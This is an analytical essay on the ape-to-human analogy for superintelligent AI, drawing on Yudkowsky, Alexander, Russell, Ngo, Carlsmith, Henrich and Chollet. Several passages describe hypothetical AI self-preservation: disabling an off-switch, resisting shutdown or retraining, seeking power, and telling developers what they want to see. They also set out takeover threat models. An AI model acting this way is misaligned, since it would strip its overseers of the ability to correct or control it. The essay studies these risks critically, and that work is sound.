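If all humans share one brain design, why their abilities differ so much is a puzzle. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* gives several examples. In 1957 William Shockley found that the top researchers in a laboratory were often at least ten times as productive as the least productive. In one year's Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for university students, a third of the entrants scored zero and someone scored 100. These differences are among people who chose the field and were good enough to enter it, though some of the spread may come from training or temperament rather than intelligence.

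Alexander found Yudkowsky's diagram convincing until he saw Grace's evidence that machines had taken decades to go from mediocre to outstanding human performance in field after field. In *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017), on his blog Slate Star Codex, he looks for an explanation but finds none fully satisfying.

He starts with harmful mutations. They can explain why people differ, but he doubts that they make those differences large compared with the gap between a mouse and an average person. That gap still seems to him immeasurably greater than the gap between an average person and Einstein.

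Perhaps people do some tasks with brains that evolved for others. Alexander imagines a girl whose parents have locked her $5,000 gaming computer so that it runs only Minecraft. She needs a calculator for her homework, so she builds one out of Minecraft blocks, and it manages a couple of operations a second. Human brains may do chess and long multiplication in a similarly roundabout way, with experts able to use more of the underlying machine. A weak player would then be close to the worst possible, and the human range would cover almost the whole scale. Driving doesn't fit this explanation, because brains did evolve to recognise objects and move around them, yet self-driving cars in 2017 seemed to Alexander to have stalled somewhere between the worst and the best human drivers.

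He thinks the best explanation for the data is that humans are enormously more intelligent than other animals. On a "zoological IQ" scale where mice score 10, chimpanzees 20 and Einstein 200, the village idiot might score 50 and an average person 100. Mutations could then spread people over 150 points without bringing any of them down to a chimpanzee's level. If a project took five years to reach 20 and continued at the same rate, it would take more than 37 years to get from the village idiot to Einstein.

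Alexander tests the diagram against brain size, which he treats as a very weak proxy for what a brain can do. In a sample of 46 men, brain volumes ran from 1,050 to 1,500 cubic centimetres, a spread of 450. Chimpanzee brains run from 275 to 500, so the smallest brain in the sample was at least 550 larger than a chimpanzee's. The two gaps are of the same order, which is surprising if the diagram is right.

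If the human range is this wide, AI would need a long time to cross it at a steady pace. But evolution produced the whole range within a few million years, which suggests that intelligence is easy to scale up once the basic design exists. Alexander compares it to a hydrogen bomb, which is very hard to invent but easy to enlarge by adding hydrogen. A wide human range therefore counts against Bostrom's "few moments" but strengthens the returns argument. Alexander notes that the comparison does not fit chess programs or self-driving cars, which took a lot of work to improve.

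Alexander's remaining suggestion is that machines are far better than people at some parts of a task and far worse at others. A self-driving car has faster reflexes than any driver but copes badly with ice or animals on the road, so its overall performance falls within the human range even though hardly any of its separate abilities do. He finds it suspicious that such different strengths and weaknesses so often average out to a human level. One of his readers replies that people only stage contests between humans and machines at tasks where both have a chance, which rules out tasks like compiling spreadsheets.

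### Whether one line can rank minds

If machines are uneven in this way, it is unclear where they belong on the line. Three imaginary minds might each get one score out of 100 for checking proofs and another for settling disputes.

| Mind | Checking proofs | Settling disputes | Average, equal weights | Average, disputes weighted 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 20 | 55 | 41 |
| B | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
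| C | 10 | 80 | 45 | 59 |

A ranks first at proofs and last at disputes, while C does the reverse. Averaging the scores puts all three on a single scale, but their order depends on the weights, and the scores don't determine which weights to use.

The distances between the minds in Yudkowsky's diagram also depend on what is measured. A commenter on Overcoming Bias noted that on a scale based on theoretical physics, Einstein would be far to the right and the average person close to a chimpanzee. On one based on language, the two humans would be close together and the chimpanzee well to the left, while on one based on visual recognition, all three would be close together. Even with an agreed measure, the distances can depend on whether they are calculated as ratios or differences. Alexander cites the encephalization quotient, which compares an animal's brain size with its body size and is about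 0.5 for mice, 2.5 for chimpanzees and 7.5 for humans. The step from mouse to chimpanzee is larger as a ratio (five times against three), but the step from chimpanzee to human is larger as a difference (5 against 2).

Neil Lawrence, a machine-learning researcher, makes a related criticism of Bostrom in *machine learning futures 6* (2016). Machine tools long ago became more precise than any human hand, and engineers can state how much more because they define precision by the tolerance of the finished parts. Bostrom's book has no such definition of intelligence, and Lawrence thinks it often combines different facets of intelligence into worst cases.

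Bostrom says in a note that he drew a single line for simplicity and could have used a surface in many dimensions instead. That is a reasonable defence of using the line to argue that there is room above human intelligence. A mind that beats another at every task ranks higher however the tasks are weighted. A superintelligence by definition far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, so it would be to the right of Einstein on almost any line.

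The defence fails for the claim about speed. People's scores on different mental tests tend to rise and fall together, so a single number summarizes a person tolerably well, but this need not hold for machines. An AI can be better than Einstein at one task and worse than the village idiot at another. Such an AI does not reach human level at any single moment, so there is no starting point for timing its progress beyond that level.

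## The gorilla problem

The village-idiot-to-Einstein scale concerns how far machines could surpass people and how soon. Knowing both would not tell us who would be in charge afterwards, which is the question Russell (2019) begins with in *Human Compatible*. Scott Alexander notes in his *Book Review* that Russell assumes only that technology keeps advancing until some machines are more intelligent than humans, not that takeoff will be very fast.

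Russell writes that about ten million years ago the ancestors of modern gorillas accidentally created the line that led to humans. "Created" is a loose word, since humans and modern gorillas descend from a common ancestor. He says gorillas now have "essentially no future beyond that which we deign to allow", and he does not want people to end up in the same position relative to machines.

Bostrom had also used gorillas in the preface to *Superintelligence*, writing that their fate depends more on humans than on the gorillas themselves. When the Oxford Martin School (2014) announced the book, it extended the point to "many animal species" and included Bostrom's qualification that people have one advantage, which is that "we get to make the first move". In a 2015 talk, Bostrom used chimpanzees instead. They are about twice as strong as a fit man, pound for pound, but their fate still depends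 on what people decide.

The worry is older than the comparison with apes. Russell traces it to 1847, when Richard Thornton, the editor of a religious journal, attacked mechanical calculators and speculated that better machines might work out how to fix their own defects and then produce ideas beyond human understanding. Samuel Butler developed the theme much further in his novel *Erewhon* (1872), in which opponents of machinery predict that machines will one day rank at least as far above people as people do above "the beasts of the field". Alan Turing mentioned the novel in a 1951 lecture and said that we should expect the machines "to take control" at some stage.

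### Control as dependence

In this argument, one species controls another when the dependence between them is lopsided. The future of gorillas depends on what both humans and gorillas do, but some human choices lead to the gorillas' extinction and others to their recovery, and gorillas can do nothing to reverse either result. Gorillas have almost no influence on the future of humans.

The definition does not require hostility or even attention. A logging company can determine the future of a group of gorillas without knowing they are there. The returns argument does not address this, since it concerns only how much a machine could accomplish.

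Carlsmith's example of chimpanzees and mice showed that superior intelligence alone does not produce such dependence. An argument from greater intelligence to control therefore also needs premises about what the machines can do and what they are trying to do.

Richard Ngo added them in *AGI safety from first principles* (2020), where AGI stands for artificial general intelligence. His name for the control argument is the "second species" argument, because humanity might become only the second most powerful "species" on Earth. He defends four claims, and holds that without a concerted effort to prevent it there is a significant chance that all of them come true:

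1. People will build AIs much more intelligent than humans.
2. Those AIs will be autonomous agents that pursue large-scale goals.
3. Their goals will conflict with ours.
4. They will gain control of humanity's future.

In the conclusion to *AGI safety from first principles*, Ngo says he is most confident of claim 1, then 4, then 3, and least confident of claim 2, judging each on the assumption that the earlier ones are true. The comparison with apes is evidence mainly for claim 4 and provides little evidence about the two claims he doubts most, which concern the goals of machines. Those doubts lower the probability of the whole argument. Someone who gave each of the four claims an 80% chance, given the ones before it, would give the whole argument only a 41% chance.

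Carlsmith relies on the comparison even less. His report uses it as background, then makes a separate case in six premises, all about the period before 2070. The first two are that people will be able to build AI systems capable of seeking power and will have strong incentives to build them. The third is that systems that never seek power in unintended ways will be much harder to build than systems that do so but still look attractive enough to deploy. The last three are that some deployed systems will seek power with very damaging results, that their power-seeking will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power, and that this loss would be an existential catastrophe, meaning it would destroy humanity's long-term potential. In April 2021 he put the chance that all six are true at about 5%, and in May 2022 he raised it to more than 10%.

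In a January 2024 essay, Carlsmith reduced the second species argument to one premise, that AGIs would be like a second advanced species more powerful than humans, and the conclusion "That's scary." He likes this as an "intuition pump", a picture that prompts a judgement without proving it. But he regrets how much it leaves out, since people can meet another species with curiosity and care as well as fear.

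### What has happened to the great apes

Apart from humans, there are seven living species of great ape. The International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), which keeps the main list of threatened species, assessed them between 2016 and 2018. It classified each as Endangered or Critically Endangered and found that all seven were declining.

| Species | IUCN category | Approximate number in the wild |
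|---|---|---|
| Western gorilla | Critically Endangered | 316,000 |
| Eastern gorilla | Critically Endangered | 5,000 to 8,000 |
| Chimpanzee | Endangered | a few hundred thousand |
| Bonobo | Endangered | at least 15,000 to 20,000 |
| Bornean orangutan | Critically Endangered | 105,000 |
| Sumatran orangutan | Critically Endangered | 14,000 |
| Tapanuli orangutan | Critically Endangered | fewer than 800 |

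Most of these estimates date from the 2010s, and they have wide margins of error because surveyors usually count the nests apes build to sleep in and estimate the number of animals from those. The IUCN lists the western gorilla as Critically Endangered despite its large population because it also considers how fast a species is declining.

People clear ape habitat for farms, plantations, timber and mines. They also hunt apes for meat, sometimes kill them for raiding crops, and capture infants to sell. Maria Voigt and colleagues estimated in 2018 that Borneo had lost more than 100,000 orangutans in sixteen years, many of them from forests that were still standing, which suggests that hunting, as well as clearance, was responsible. Disease is the third main cause of apes' decline. In 2002 and 2003, Ebola killed about 5,000 gorillas in one part of the Republic of Congo, and apes also catch respiratory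 infections from people. Populations recover slowly because a female gorilla usually gives birth only once every four or five years, and an orangutan even less often.

Mountain gorillas, a subspecies of the eastern gorilla, are the exception. They live in the Virunga volcanoes, on the borders of Rwanda, Uganda and the Democratic Republic of Congo, and in the Bwindi forest, mostly in Uganda. Census teams in the Virungas counted about 254 in 1981, 380 in 2003, 480 in 2010 and 604 in 2015–16, though more thorough searching probably accounts for some of the latest increase. A 2018 count found 459 more in and around Bwindi, bringing the total to 1,063. The IUCN moved the subspecies from Critically Endangered to Endangered that year.

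This recovery took more than ordinary protection. Martha Robbins and colleagues (2011), in *Extreme Conservation Leads to Recovery of the Virunga Mountain Gorillas*, compared two sets of gorilla groups between 1967 and 2008. Intensive patrols protected both sets from poachers. One set was also used to people, so staff could guard each group every day and vets could treat snare injuries and other life-threatening conditions. Those groups grew by 4.1% a year, fast enough to double in about 17 years, while the others shrank by 0.7% a year.

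The eastern gorilla's other subspecies, Grauer's gorilla, lives in the east of the Democratic Republic of Congo, where civil war brought armed groups and miners into the forest. Its numbers fell from about 16,900 in the mid-1990s to an estimated 3,800 two decades later. Researchers have since raised the second estimate to 6,800.

Apes have a good deal of legal protection, but people wrote the laws, brought the court petitions and decided the outcomes. CITES, the treaty on trade in endangered species, bans international commercial trade in wild-caught great apes, and the countries where they live prohibit killing them. A 2010 European Union directive bars experiments on them except in rare emergencies. In 2015 the United States extended its endangered-species protection to captive chimpanzees. Courts have been less willing to recognize apes as having rights. In 2016 an Argentine judge ordered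 a zoo to release a chimpanzee named Cecilia to a sanctuary, but New York courts rejected similar petitions.

### Harm without hostility

Hardly anyone who harms apes is trying to wipe them out. Farmers clear forest for land, and miners dig for ore. The decline of the apes is therefore good evidence that a powerful agent can ruin a weaker one while pursuing an unrelated aim.

Russell's imagined AI disasters follow this pattern. In one, people ask a machine to stop the oceans from becoming more acidic but don't think to specify that the air must stay breathable. The machine develops a catalyst that restores the oceans quickly, but the reaction uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere and everyone suffocates.

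The two subspecies of eastern gorilla show how much the fate of weaker animals can vary under the same stronger species. Mountain gorillas have done well because people pay for rangers and vets, partly with money from gorilla tourism. Grauer's gorillas have fared worse because they lived in a war zone. Neither subspecies did anything to earn its treatment, and both could do little if people changed their minds.

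Gorilla conservation offers some comfort, since it shows that a stronger party can come to value a weaker one and go to considerable trouble for it. But people protect gorillas because they find them moving, interesting or profitable, and those motives come from human psychology and economies. Whether a machine would have similar motives depends on how people build it, so the success of conservation cannot be used to estimate how likely a machine would be to protect humans.

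The comparison with gorillas may also understate one danger. Gorillas don't threaten human plans, so people have little reason to act against them as a species. But people could switch an AI off or retrain it, which would give a machine with conflicting goals a reason to work against them. An AI that sought power would be trying to defeat the people containing it. Carlsmith contrasts this with a nuclear accident, where the contamination is hard to clean up but isn't trying to stay or spread.

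### People design AI, and gorillas did not design us

Developers choose an AI's training data, test its behaviour and decide whether to release it, whereas no ape chose which traits humans would evolve. Russell accepts this difference when he compares superintelligent AI with the arrival of an alien civilisation, adding that AI is "something over which we have some say".

The forum post *Against most AI risk analogies* (2024) makes this point most forcefully. It objects to AI researcher Ajeya Cotra's comparison of training AI to raising a lion cub or a baby chimpanzee that might tear off your face when it grows up. The post asks why she did not choose a golden retriever, which would illustrate the opposite outcome equally well. It predicts that AIs will learn from human data, share many of our concepts and fill roles that people design for them, and that developers will inspect them and keep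 the ones that behave well.

Golden retrievers are a better comparison than gorillas in one respect, because people did shape them. Breeders successfully selected for friendliness over many generations. But the breeders were far more intelligent than the dogs, could easily tell a friendly dog from a dangerous one, and could survive a mistake. If AI becomes much more intelligent than its developers, they will have to judge behaviour they may not fully understand, from systems that may be able to detect what the developers want to see. Neither animal is a precedent for a weaker party deliberately shaping a stronger one.

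Russell replies that design gives people control only if they can specify what they want. He calls this the King Midas problem, after the king who asked that everything he touched turn to gold and then starved. A machine asked to cure cancer as fast as possible, he suggests, might induce tumours in the entire population to test more drugs at once. Engineers find such omissions in ordinary products during trials. A self-driving car can fail in a simulator or with a professional driver at the wheel, but Russell argues that there is no simulator or second attempt for a system with global effects.

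His examples are weaker now than they were in 2019. They describe a machine that takes a short instruction literally, whereas language models learn a lot about what people mean and would readily point out that patients don't want to be given cancer. Understanding what people want is still different from acting on it. Carlsmith also says that whether our control over AI's development will be adequate is a "substantially further question".

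Butterick, in *Domination*, rejects a cruder form of the objection, the assumption that we control AI because we made it in our own image. He treats Russell's gorilla problem as a neat statement of that fallacy. Making something does not guarantee control over it, but being able to test and correct it is a real advantage that gorillas did not have with humans.

People have a choice that gorillas lacked, and the surest way to use it would be not to build the machines at all. Russell thinks governments and companies are very unlikely to do this, because he values human-level AI in the thousands of trillions of dollars and doubts that anyone could enforce a ban on ideas that researchers work out on whiteboards. If he is right, people may be unable to agree not to build them.

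### Whether a machine would want power

Humans come from a long line of animals that struggled to survive, and intelligence served drives they already had. Ngo acknowledges in *AGI safety from first principles* that human success also depended on a "relentless drive to survive and thrive", without which we would not have got anywhere. He concedes that his arguments about AI goals may rely too much on treating machines like people, though he sees no clear way to reason about generally intelligent systems without doing so.

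The psychologist Steven Pinker and the AI researcher Yann LeCun find this difference reassuring. Pinker says that stories of AI takeover project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence, and LeCun expects no instinct for self-preservation unless developers build one in. Russell cites both remarks in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* and answers that no instinct is necessary. A machine whose only objective is to fetch coffee cannot do so if someone switches it off first, so a sufficiently intelligent one will find a reason to disable the switch. Acquiring money and computing power would similarly help with almost any objective. Such aims are "instrumental" because the machine pursues them for the sake of something else.

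Russell's reasoning is sound for the kind of machine he describes, which plans well ahead and cares about only one fixed objective. It doesn't show that every intelligent system would be like that. An AI might carry out short tasks and stop, or one of its aims might be to obey its operators.

Russell's own proposal relies on the same gap. Alexander's *Book Review* explains that the machine treats its owner's instructions as evidence about what she really wants, and is never certain what that is. Suppose she asks for paperclips and the machine starts turning her dog into them. She shouts and reaches for the switch, which the machine takes as evidence that it has misunderstood. Since it aims to satisfy her actual wishes, it now has a reason to let her switch it off.

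If that can work, resistance to being switched off comes from certainty about a fixed objective, and a very intelligent machine could lack that certainty. However, Alexander describes serious difficulties. A machine that had never considered that someone might value paperclips more at weekends could not learn this from any amount of evidence, while one that considered every possibility might never learn anything general. The lack of evolved drives therefore makes a power-seeking AI less inevitable than the comparison with humans suggests, but developers still have to make sure that planning doesn't lead an AI to similar aims.

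### The comparison in public debate

Writers for a general audience still use the gorilla much as Bostrom did. In *How to Avoid the Fate of the Gorilla*, a November essay on AI and tariffs, Cocke (2026) says that if people decided to annihilate gorillas, the apes would stand no chance against human intelligence and our ability to coordinate. This is surely true, but it makes the danger sound like a deliberate attack, when the great apes are in decline without anyone having decided to destroy them. Cocke also mentions coordination, which many researchers regard as a rival explanation of human power.

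In September 2026, Mike Brock attacked the gorilla comparison in *The Gorilla Is Not an Argument*, after hearing it repeatedly on political podcasts. He complains that guests ask listeners to imagine being the gorilla before anyone has said what intelligence means. He argues that the comparison helps listeners picture helplessness but does not establish which capacities would make people helpless before a machine. He wants advocates to say what the machine could do and how that would give it power over people who may oppose it.

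*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, a philosophy paper from February (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026), strengthens his complaint. It predicts that AI will be superhuman in some domains and subhuman in others, in combinations not seen in people. "More intelligent than us" would then describe such a system poorly and give little basis for predicting who would control whom.

Russell had already answered a stronger version of this point, made by Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*. Kelly argued that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" is meaningless. Russell replied that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than people, even for strings of digits, and that this has not helped them. An uneven set of abilities can still bring control if it includes the right ones. This answers Kelly, but it doesn't settle Brock's question of which abilities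 those are.

Carlsmith's list of scientific research, engineering, persuasion and strategy reasonably answers the first half of Brock's demand, but the second half is harder to answer. Ngo expects misaligned AIs to gain control through superior intelligence, technology and coordination, but says this depends on how fast AI develops, how transparent the systems are, how tightly people restrict them in use and how well people cooperate politically and economically. Gorillas had no influence over anything comparable while humans were evolving.

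## The case that human power comes from culture and cooperation

Brock asked which abilities would let a machine make people helpless. A similar question is which abilities let people make gorillas and chimpanzees helpless. Henrich thinks it was mainly the ability to learn from one another. People rely on techniques that earlier generations gradually improved to the point where no individual could have invented them alone. Anthropologists call this process cumulative culture.

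Henrich set out the case in his 2015 book, *The Secret of Our Success*. In a 2016 lecture of the same name, based on the book, he said, "It's not our intelligence." If he is right, premise 3 of the returns argument is at best incomplete, because the decisive difference between humans and chimpanzees is in how individuals learn from and cooperate with each other, rather than in their individual brains.

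### Explorers who starved where others lived well

In 1845 Sir John Franklin took two ships and 128 officers and men into the Canadian Arctic to look for a north-west passage. They had provisions for years, fuel and a well-stocked library, according to John Kay's 2018 review of *The Secret of Our Success*. Ice trapped the ships off King William Island in September 1846. According to *Franklin expedition lead exposure*, the 105 men still alive set off on foot in April 1848, and none survived. Inuit had lived in the area for generations. They called a nearby bay Uqsuqtuuq, or "lots of fat", according to Holmes's 2016 magazine article, also called *The Secret of Our Success*.

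Robert Burke, William Wills and John King ran out of food at Cooper Creek in 1861, on their way back from crossing Australia. The local Yandruwandha people gave them fish, and the three men saw them making bread from a fern called nardoo. The men made their own and ate plenty of it, but kept starving. The BBC's *How do people learn to cook a poisonous plant safely?* explains that nardoo contains an enzyme that destroys vitamin B1. The Yandruwandha roasted the spores, ground them with water and exposed the cakes to ash, and each step made the food less toxic. Burke and Wills died, but King survived because the Yandruwandha looked after him until help came.

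Explorers have failed in tropical forest too, not only in deserts and on sea ice, which are a long way from the places where humans evolved. In 1854 Lieutenant Isaac Strain led 27 Americans across the Isthmus of Darien in Panama, against the advice of the Cuna people who lived there. When their fishhook broke, they could not make another. They repeatedly poisoned themselves with plants and animals, and six of them died before a British party with Cuna guides found the rest.

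These men had normal human intelligence and strong reasons to use it. Henrich points out that any local adolescent could have done what Burke and Wills could not. The Franklin case is less clear, since lead poisoning may have weakened the crew, and a hundred men in one place would have been hard to feed by hunting. Still, the three stories are good evidence that human intelligence, without local knowledge, often can't keep people alive for even a year or two. They don't show that intelligence was useless to the Inuit or the Yandruwandha, whose ancestors had to discover that knowledge.

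Some of that knowledge would be hard for even a very clever person to discover. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages* repeats Henrich's example of bitter manioc, a root that contains cyanide. Leaching and toasting make it edible, and people do better by copying how their elders do this than by thinking for themselves. A cook who stopped as soon as the bitterness was gone would be reasoning sensibly from the evidence but would slowly poison the family, because cyanide does harm over the years in amounts too small to taste.

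### Tasmania

If technology depends on how many people learn from one another, a population that becomes isolated should lose some of its technology even though its members remain as intelligent. Henrich's best-known example is Tasmania. People walked there from mainland Australia about 34,000 years ago, and the rising sea cut them off between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. Europeans later found about 4,000 Tasmanians with a toolkit of some 24 items. Aboriginal people across the strait in Victoria had nearly all of these and hundreds more, including nets, boomerangs and several kinds of fishing spear.

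Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, argued that the Tasmanians had lost skills their ancestors possessed. At Rocky Cape, archaeologists found one bone tool for every three stone tools from 7,000 years ago, but only one for every fifteen from 4,000 years ago. Bone tools vanish from the record about 3,500 years ago, and fish bones disappear at around the same time. Early European visitors reported that Tasmanians were disgusted by the idea of eating fish.

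He explained the losses with a simple model. In each generation, *N* learners try to copy the most skilled person. A typical learner falls short by an amount *α*, but the results vary, with a spread of *β*, so a lucky or inventive few may do better than the person they copied. The average change in skill per generation is

Δ*z* = −*α* + *β*(0.577 + ln *N*).

The first term is the loss from imperfect copying. The second is the gain from having many learners, since the best of a large group is likely to be better than the best of a small one. Skill therefore grows only if *N* is larger than e<sup>*α*/*β* − 0.577</sup>. Suppose *α*/*β* is 5 for an easy skill and 9 for a hard one. The easy skill needs about 83 learners and the hard one about 4,550, so a population of 4,000 would keep improving at the easy skill while slowly losing the hard one.

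Vaesen, Collard and colleagues disputed both the model and the history in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (2016). They say bone points are the only kind of artefact the Tasmanians are known to have given up. Making one took little more than breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on a rough surface. Yet Tasmanians went on making woven baskets, seaworthy bark canoes and waterproof shelters, which are all harder to make. According to the model, they should have lost the harder skills first.

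The evidence about fish is also disputed. Henrich acknowledged in 2004 that the old fish bones might have come from the stomachs of butchered seals, but he thought it would be just as puzzling if Tasmanians had never fished. According to Taylor's *The polemics of making fire in Tasmania*, the archaeologist Rhys Jones had evidence from ancient rubbish heaps that Tasmanians stopped eating fish, but none for his later claim that they forgot how to make fire.

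Henrich has the stronger argument about the model itself. Vaesen and colleagues objected that children in small societies learn mostly from their parents, and that if they learn only from parents, population size makes no difference. Henrich, Boyd and colleagues replied in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution* that the 2004 paper had already covered this. If learners copy the best person a fraction *p* of the time and their parents otherwise, the right-hand side of the equation is *p* times as large. Change is slower, but the critical population stays the same unless *p* is zero. They add that Aka foragers in central Africa, for instance, learn from great hunters as well as from their parents.

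Comparisons between societies favour the critics. Vaesen and colleagues counted eight studies that tested population size against other explanations, such as how risky the environment is. Two found that larger populations had more complex technology, and six found no such effect. Henrich and colleagues reply that studies should measure how many people exchange knowledge, including with neighbouring groups, rather than the census population. *Modelling effects of inter-group contact* supports this with simulations in which even rare contact with a larger population enlarges a group's toolkit. But the theory will be hard to test until someone measures these exchanges in many societies. Laboratory results are also mixed. *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* (Fay, De Kleine and colleagues, 2019) found that paper planes improved over successive generations of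 students in small groups but not in larger ones.

Tasmania is therefore weak evidence that a small population loses technology. Henrich and colleagues replied that little in the theory depends on the case, and they left it for a separate paper. The contrast with Victoria is more useful here because the two groups had no known difference in their brains, yet their toolkits differed perhaps tenfold. Brains alone cannot explain how much technology a society has.

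### Hanson on sharing

In his debate with Yudkowsky, Hanson similarly argued that humans outgrew other animals because they could share what they learned, and that later growth came largely from sharing it better. That growth accelerated twice without requiring a new kind of brain. By his estimates, the human economy doubled about every 250,000 years among hunter-gatherers, every 1,000 years among farmers, and every 15 years or so since industrialization.

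Growth can therefore speed up enormously without better brains. This leaves open how much faster growth would be with better brains, as Yudkowsky's reply about economic history implies.

*The intelligence explosion revisited* (Jebari and Lundborg, 2018) usefully distinguishes "intelligence", an individual's cognitive capacity, from "techne", the more general ability to solve problems, for example with technological artefacts. In these terms, Hanson argued that techne grows through exchange among many people and firms. He doubted that a single AI project could outgrow the rest of the world if it kept its discoveries to itself, because it would then have to do without everyone else's.

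### Chollet and Yudkowsky

François Chollet, who created the deep-learning library Keras, used the cultural view to argue against the possibility of runaway AI in his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. He argued that human intelligence is largely stored outside the brain, in books, tools, mathematics and institutions, and that "our brains are modules in a cognitive system much larger than ourselves". He cited feral children, who he said can no longer learn language after growing up without human company. He also observed that people with exceptionally high IQs don't have exceptional power over the world. He concluded that it will take a whole civilisation to build superhuman AI, and that such an AI will be no more able than any individual human to build its own successor alone.

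Yudkowsky responded the same year in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). He compared feral children to people who grow up without visual input. Their visual cortex doesn't develop properly, but that doesn't mean the ability to see is stored in light. Genes can come to rely on anything present in every childhood, and our ancestors always grew up with both light and other people. Children's need for culture therefore doesn't show how much of their intelligence culture contains.

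This is a good answer to the argument from feral children, which was already weak because such children are few and have usually suffered severe neglect. It doesn't apply to Burke and Wills, who grew up among people, went to school and had fully developed adult minds, yet could not survive without knowledge that other people had.

Yudkowsky's other main example is the board game Go. People built up their knowledge of the game over centuries, and he doubts that even von Neumann could have rediscovered that knowledge alone and then beaten the best players. DeepMind's AlphaGo started from records of human games. Less than two years later, its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started with only the rules and became far better than any human after three days of playing against itself. Yudkowsky asks why a machine could not overtake human science in the same way, since civilisation "didn't learn from aliens"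 and also had to teach itself.

AlphaGo Zero could learn Go without studying human games partly because a computer can simulate the game completely. It could play millions of games and know for certain who had won each one. Someone who wants to know whether a new way of preparing nardoo, an Australian fern, is safe has to eat it for weeks. A machine may need little accumulated human knowledge in fields where it can check its own answers quickly, such as Go or formal mathematics. But when experiments are slow or dangerous, people depend on the results of past trials preserved by culture, which thinking alone cannot replace.

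Yudkowsky also doubts that combining many brains adds much. Garry Kasparov once won a game of chess against thousands of people, who discussed their moves in an online forum led by four chess masters. This is fair evidence that adding more people at once can be inefficient, because speech is a slow way to connect brains. But Kasparov had studied what generations of players had worked out, so his win is not evidence against the power of knowledge accumulated over time.

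### Why the credit cannot be divided

A broader reply to Henrich is that culture needed brains able to learn it and pass it on. Chimpanzees could not have learned to hunt seals from the Inuit, as Franklin's crew could have.

Yudkowsky uses thirty-seven as an example of a concept beyond chimpanzees, but grasping such numbers also depends on culture. Henrich mentions the Oksapmin of Papua New Guinea, whose traditional counting system stops at 27. They have the same kind of brain as anyone else, so the ability to think about thirty-seven must come partly from a culturally inherited number system. However, an Oksapmin child can learn a longer system at school, and a chimpanzee can't.

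Henrich accepts that brains matter. He told Harvard Magazine (2023) that the human brain tripled in size over the last two million years because of the need to acquire, store and organise cultural information. On this account, techniques such as cooking and tracking favoured brains that could learn them, and larger brains then let people accumulate more techniques.

When two factors are both necessary, it makes little sense to ask what share of the result each produced. Suppose a species' power equals the quality of its brains multiplied by the size of its culture, and our ancestors started with a value of 1 for each.

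| | Culture = 1 | Culture = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| **Brain = 1** | 1 | 100 |
| **Brain = 3** | 3 | 300 |

Suppose better brains multiply power by 3 and culture multiplies it by 100, so power rises from 1 to 300 whichever comes first. If brains improve first, they add 2 and culture adds the other 297, so brains seem to deserve less than 1% of the credit. If culture grows first, it adds 99 and brains add 200, which gives brains 67%.

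Counting in ratios would avoid the problem only if brains and culture could vary independently. In the table, brains triple power and culture multiplies it by a hundred, whichever comes first. But the top right corner of the table is hypothetical, because no species with a chimpanzee's brain has ever had a human culture.

If power is brains multiplied by culture, improving brains from 3 to 4 adds 1 unit of power when culture is 1, and 100 units when culture is 100. In this model, culture makes a better mind more valuable by giving it more to work with. Henrich's evidence would imply low returns to intelligence only if culture mostly replaced thinking, as it does for a cook who follows a manioc recipe without knowing why it works. But culture seems closer to multiplying the thinking of a scientist who has a library and a laboratory.

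### What this means for AI

The cultural view gives some reason to expect little from a lone machine slightly more intelligent than a person. If it studied an unfamiliar disease, it would have to wait for the results of new experiments, as a person would. If it had to build its own science and industry from nothing, it would be in much the same position as Strain's party without their fishhook.

But AI systems don't have to work alone or start from nothing. Yudkowsky notes that each new human must learn from scratch "instead of copying and pasting the knowledge". Raising and training an engineer takes more than twenty years, whereas a company that has trained one capable model can run as many copies as its computers allow, each with all the skills of the original. In Henrich's equation, exact copying removes the loss *α*, and therefore removes the minimum population needed to maintain a difficult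 skill such as making bone tools.

Copying an AI only preserves the skills it already has. In the model, improvement comes from the spread *β*, but identical copies given the same task tend to make the same mistakes, so a thousand copies may explore less than a thousand different people would. If two copies later learn different things, their developers can't simply add the two sets of changes together, and may have to pass the lessons on through text or further training, which loses some detail.

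Training on vast amounts of text also gives language models much of human culture from the start, but not all of it. Franklin's crew died despite their library because the books didn't contain the Inuit knowledge they needed. Much practical knowledge in laboratories, factories and farms is still unwritten, and a machine can learn it only from the people who have it or by trial and error.

The computer scientist Boaz Barak, responding to Chollet in 2017, agreed that intelligence alone rarely explains why some individuals greatly influenced history. But he disagreed that progress must stay steady. He argued that science speeds up because its results become tools for more science. Physicists use computer simulations, for example, and quantum physics helps engineers build better computers. He added that a simulated population of average humans would also speed up discovery if it were larger and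 ran faster than the real one. Henrich's account of human success therefore makes a single brilliant machine less worrying, but it is a reason to take seriously a large number of ordinary machines that learn from each other.

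## The case that the step from ape to human cannot be repeated

If a small change in the brain made human culture possible, another small change might bring much less, because people already have culture. Such one-time gains come from crossing a threshold that cannot be crossed again. If they account for most of the difference in power between humans and chimpanzees, premise 4 of the returns argument is doubtful. Minds more capable than ours could exist without having as great an advantage over us as we have over chimpanzees.

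Writers have suggested two such thresholds. One is the ability to accumulate knowledge, and the other is the ability to think about anything thinkable.

### From zero to one

Vinding (2020), in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, calls the gap between modern humans and chimpanzees "a zero-to-one difference that cannot be repeated". Humans, unlike chimpanzees, have symbolic language, which they can use to state theories and improve them. Physicists already predict the motion of the planets very accurately, so a more intelligent being could improve those predictions only slightly. Biologists have also worked out the basics of evolution, which can be discovered for the first time only once.

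His other example is technology that builds on earlier technology. Some animals use sticks and stones, but only humans have gone from living on the energy in their food to harvesting hundreds of quintillions of joules a year. Vinding regards further increases as merely quantitative. He also places the leap late in human history. Early humans probably had much the same potential to learn mathematics as people today, but they had no culture that could teach it. He therefore doubts that a better "brain" in a single machine would suddenly put it far ahead of everyone else, though he says this doesn't justify complacency about AI.

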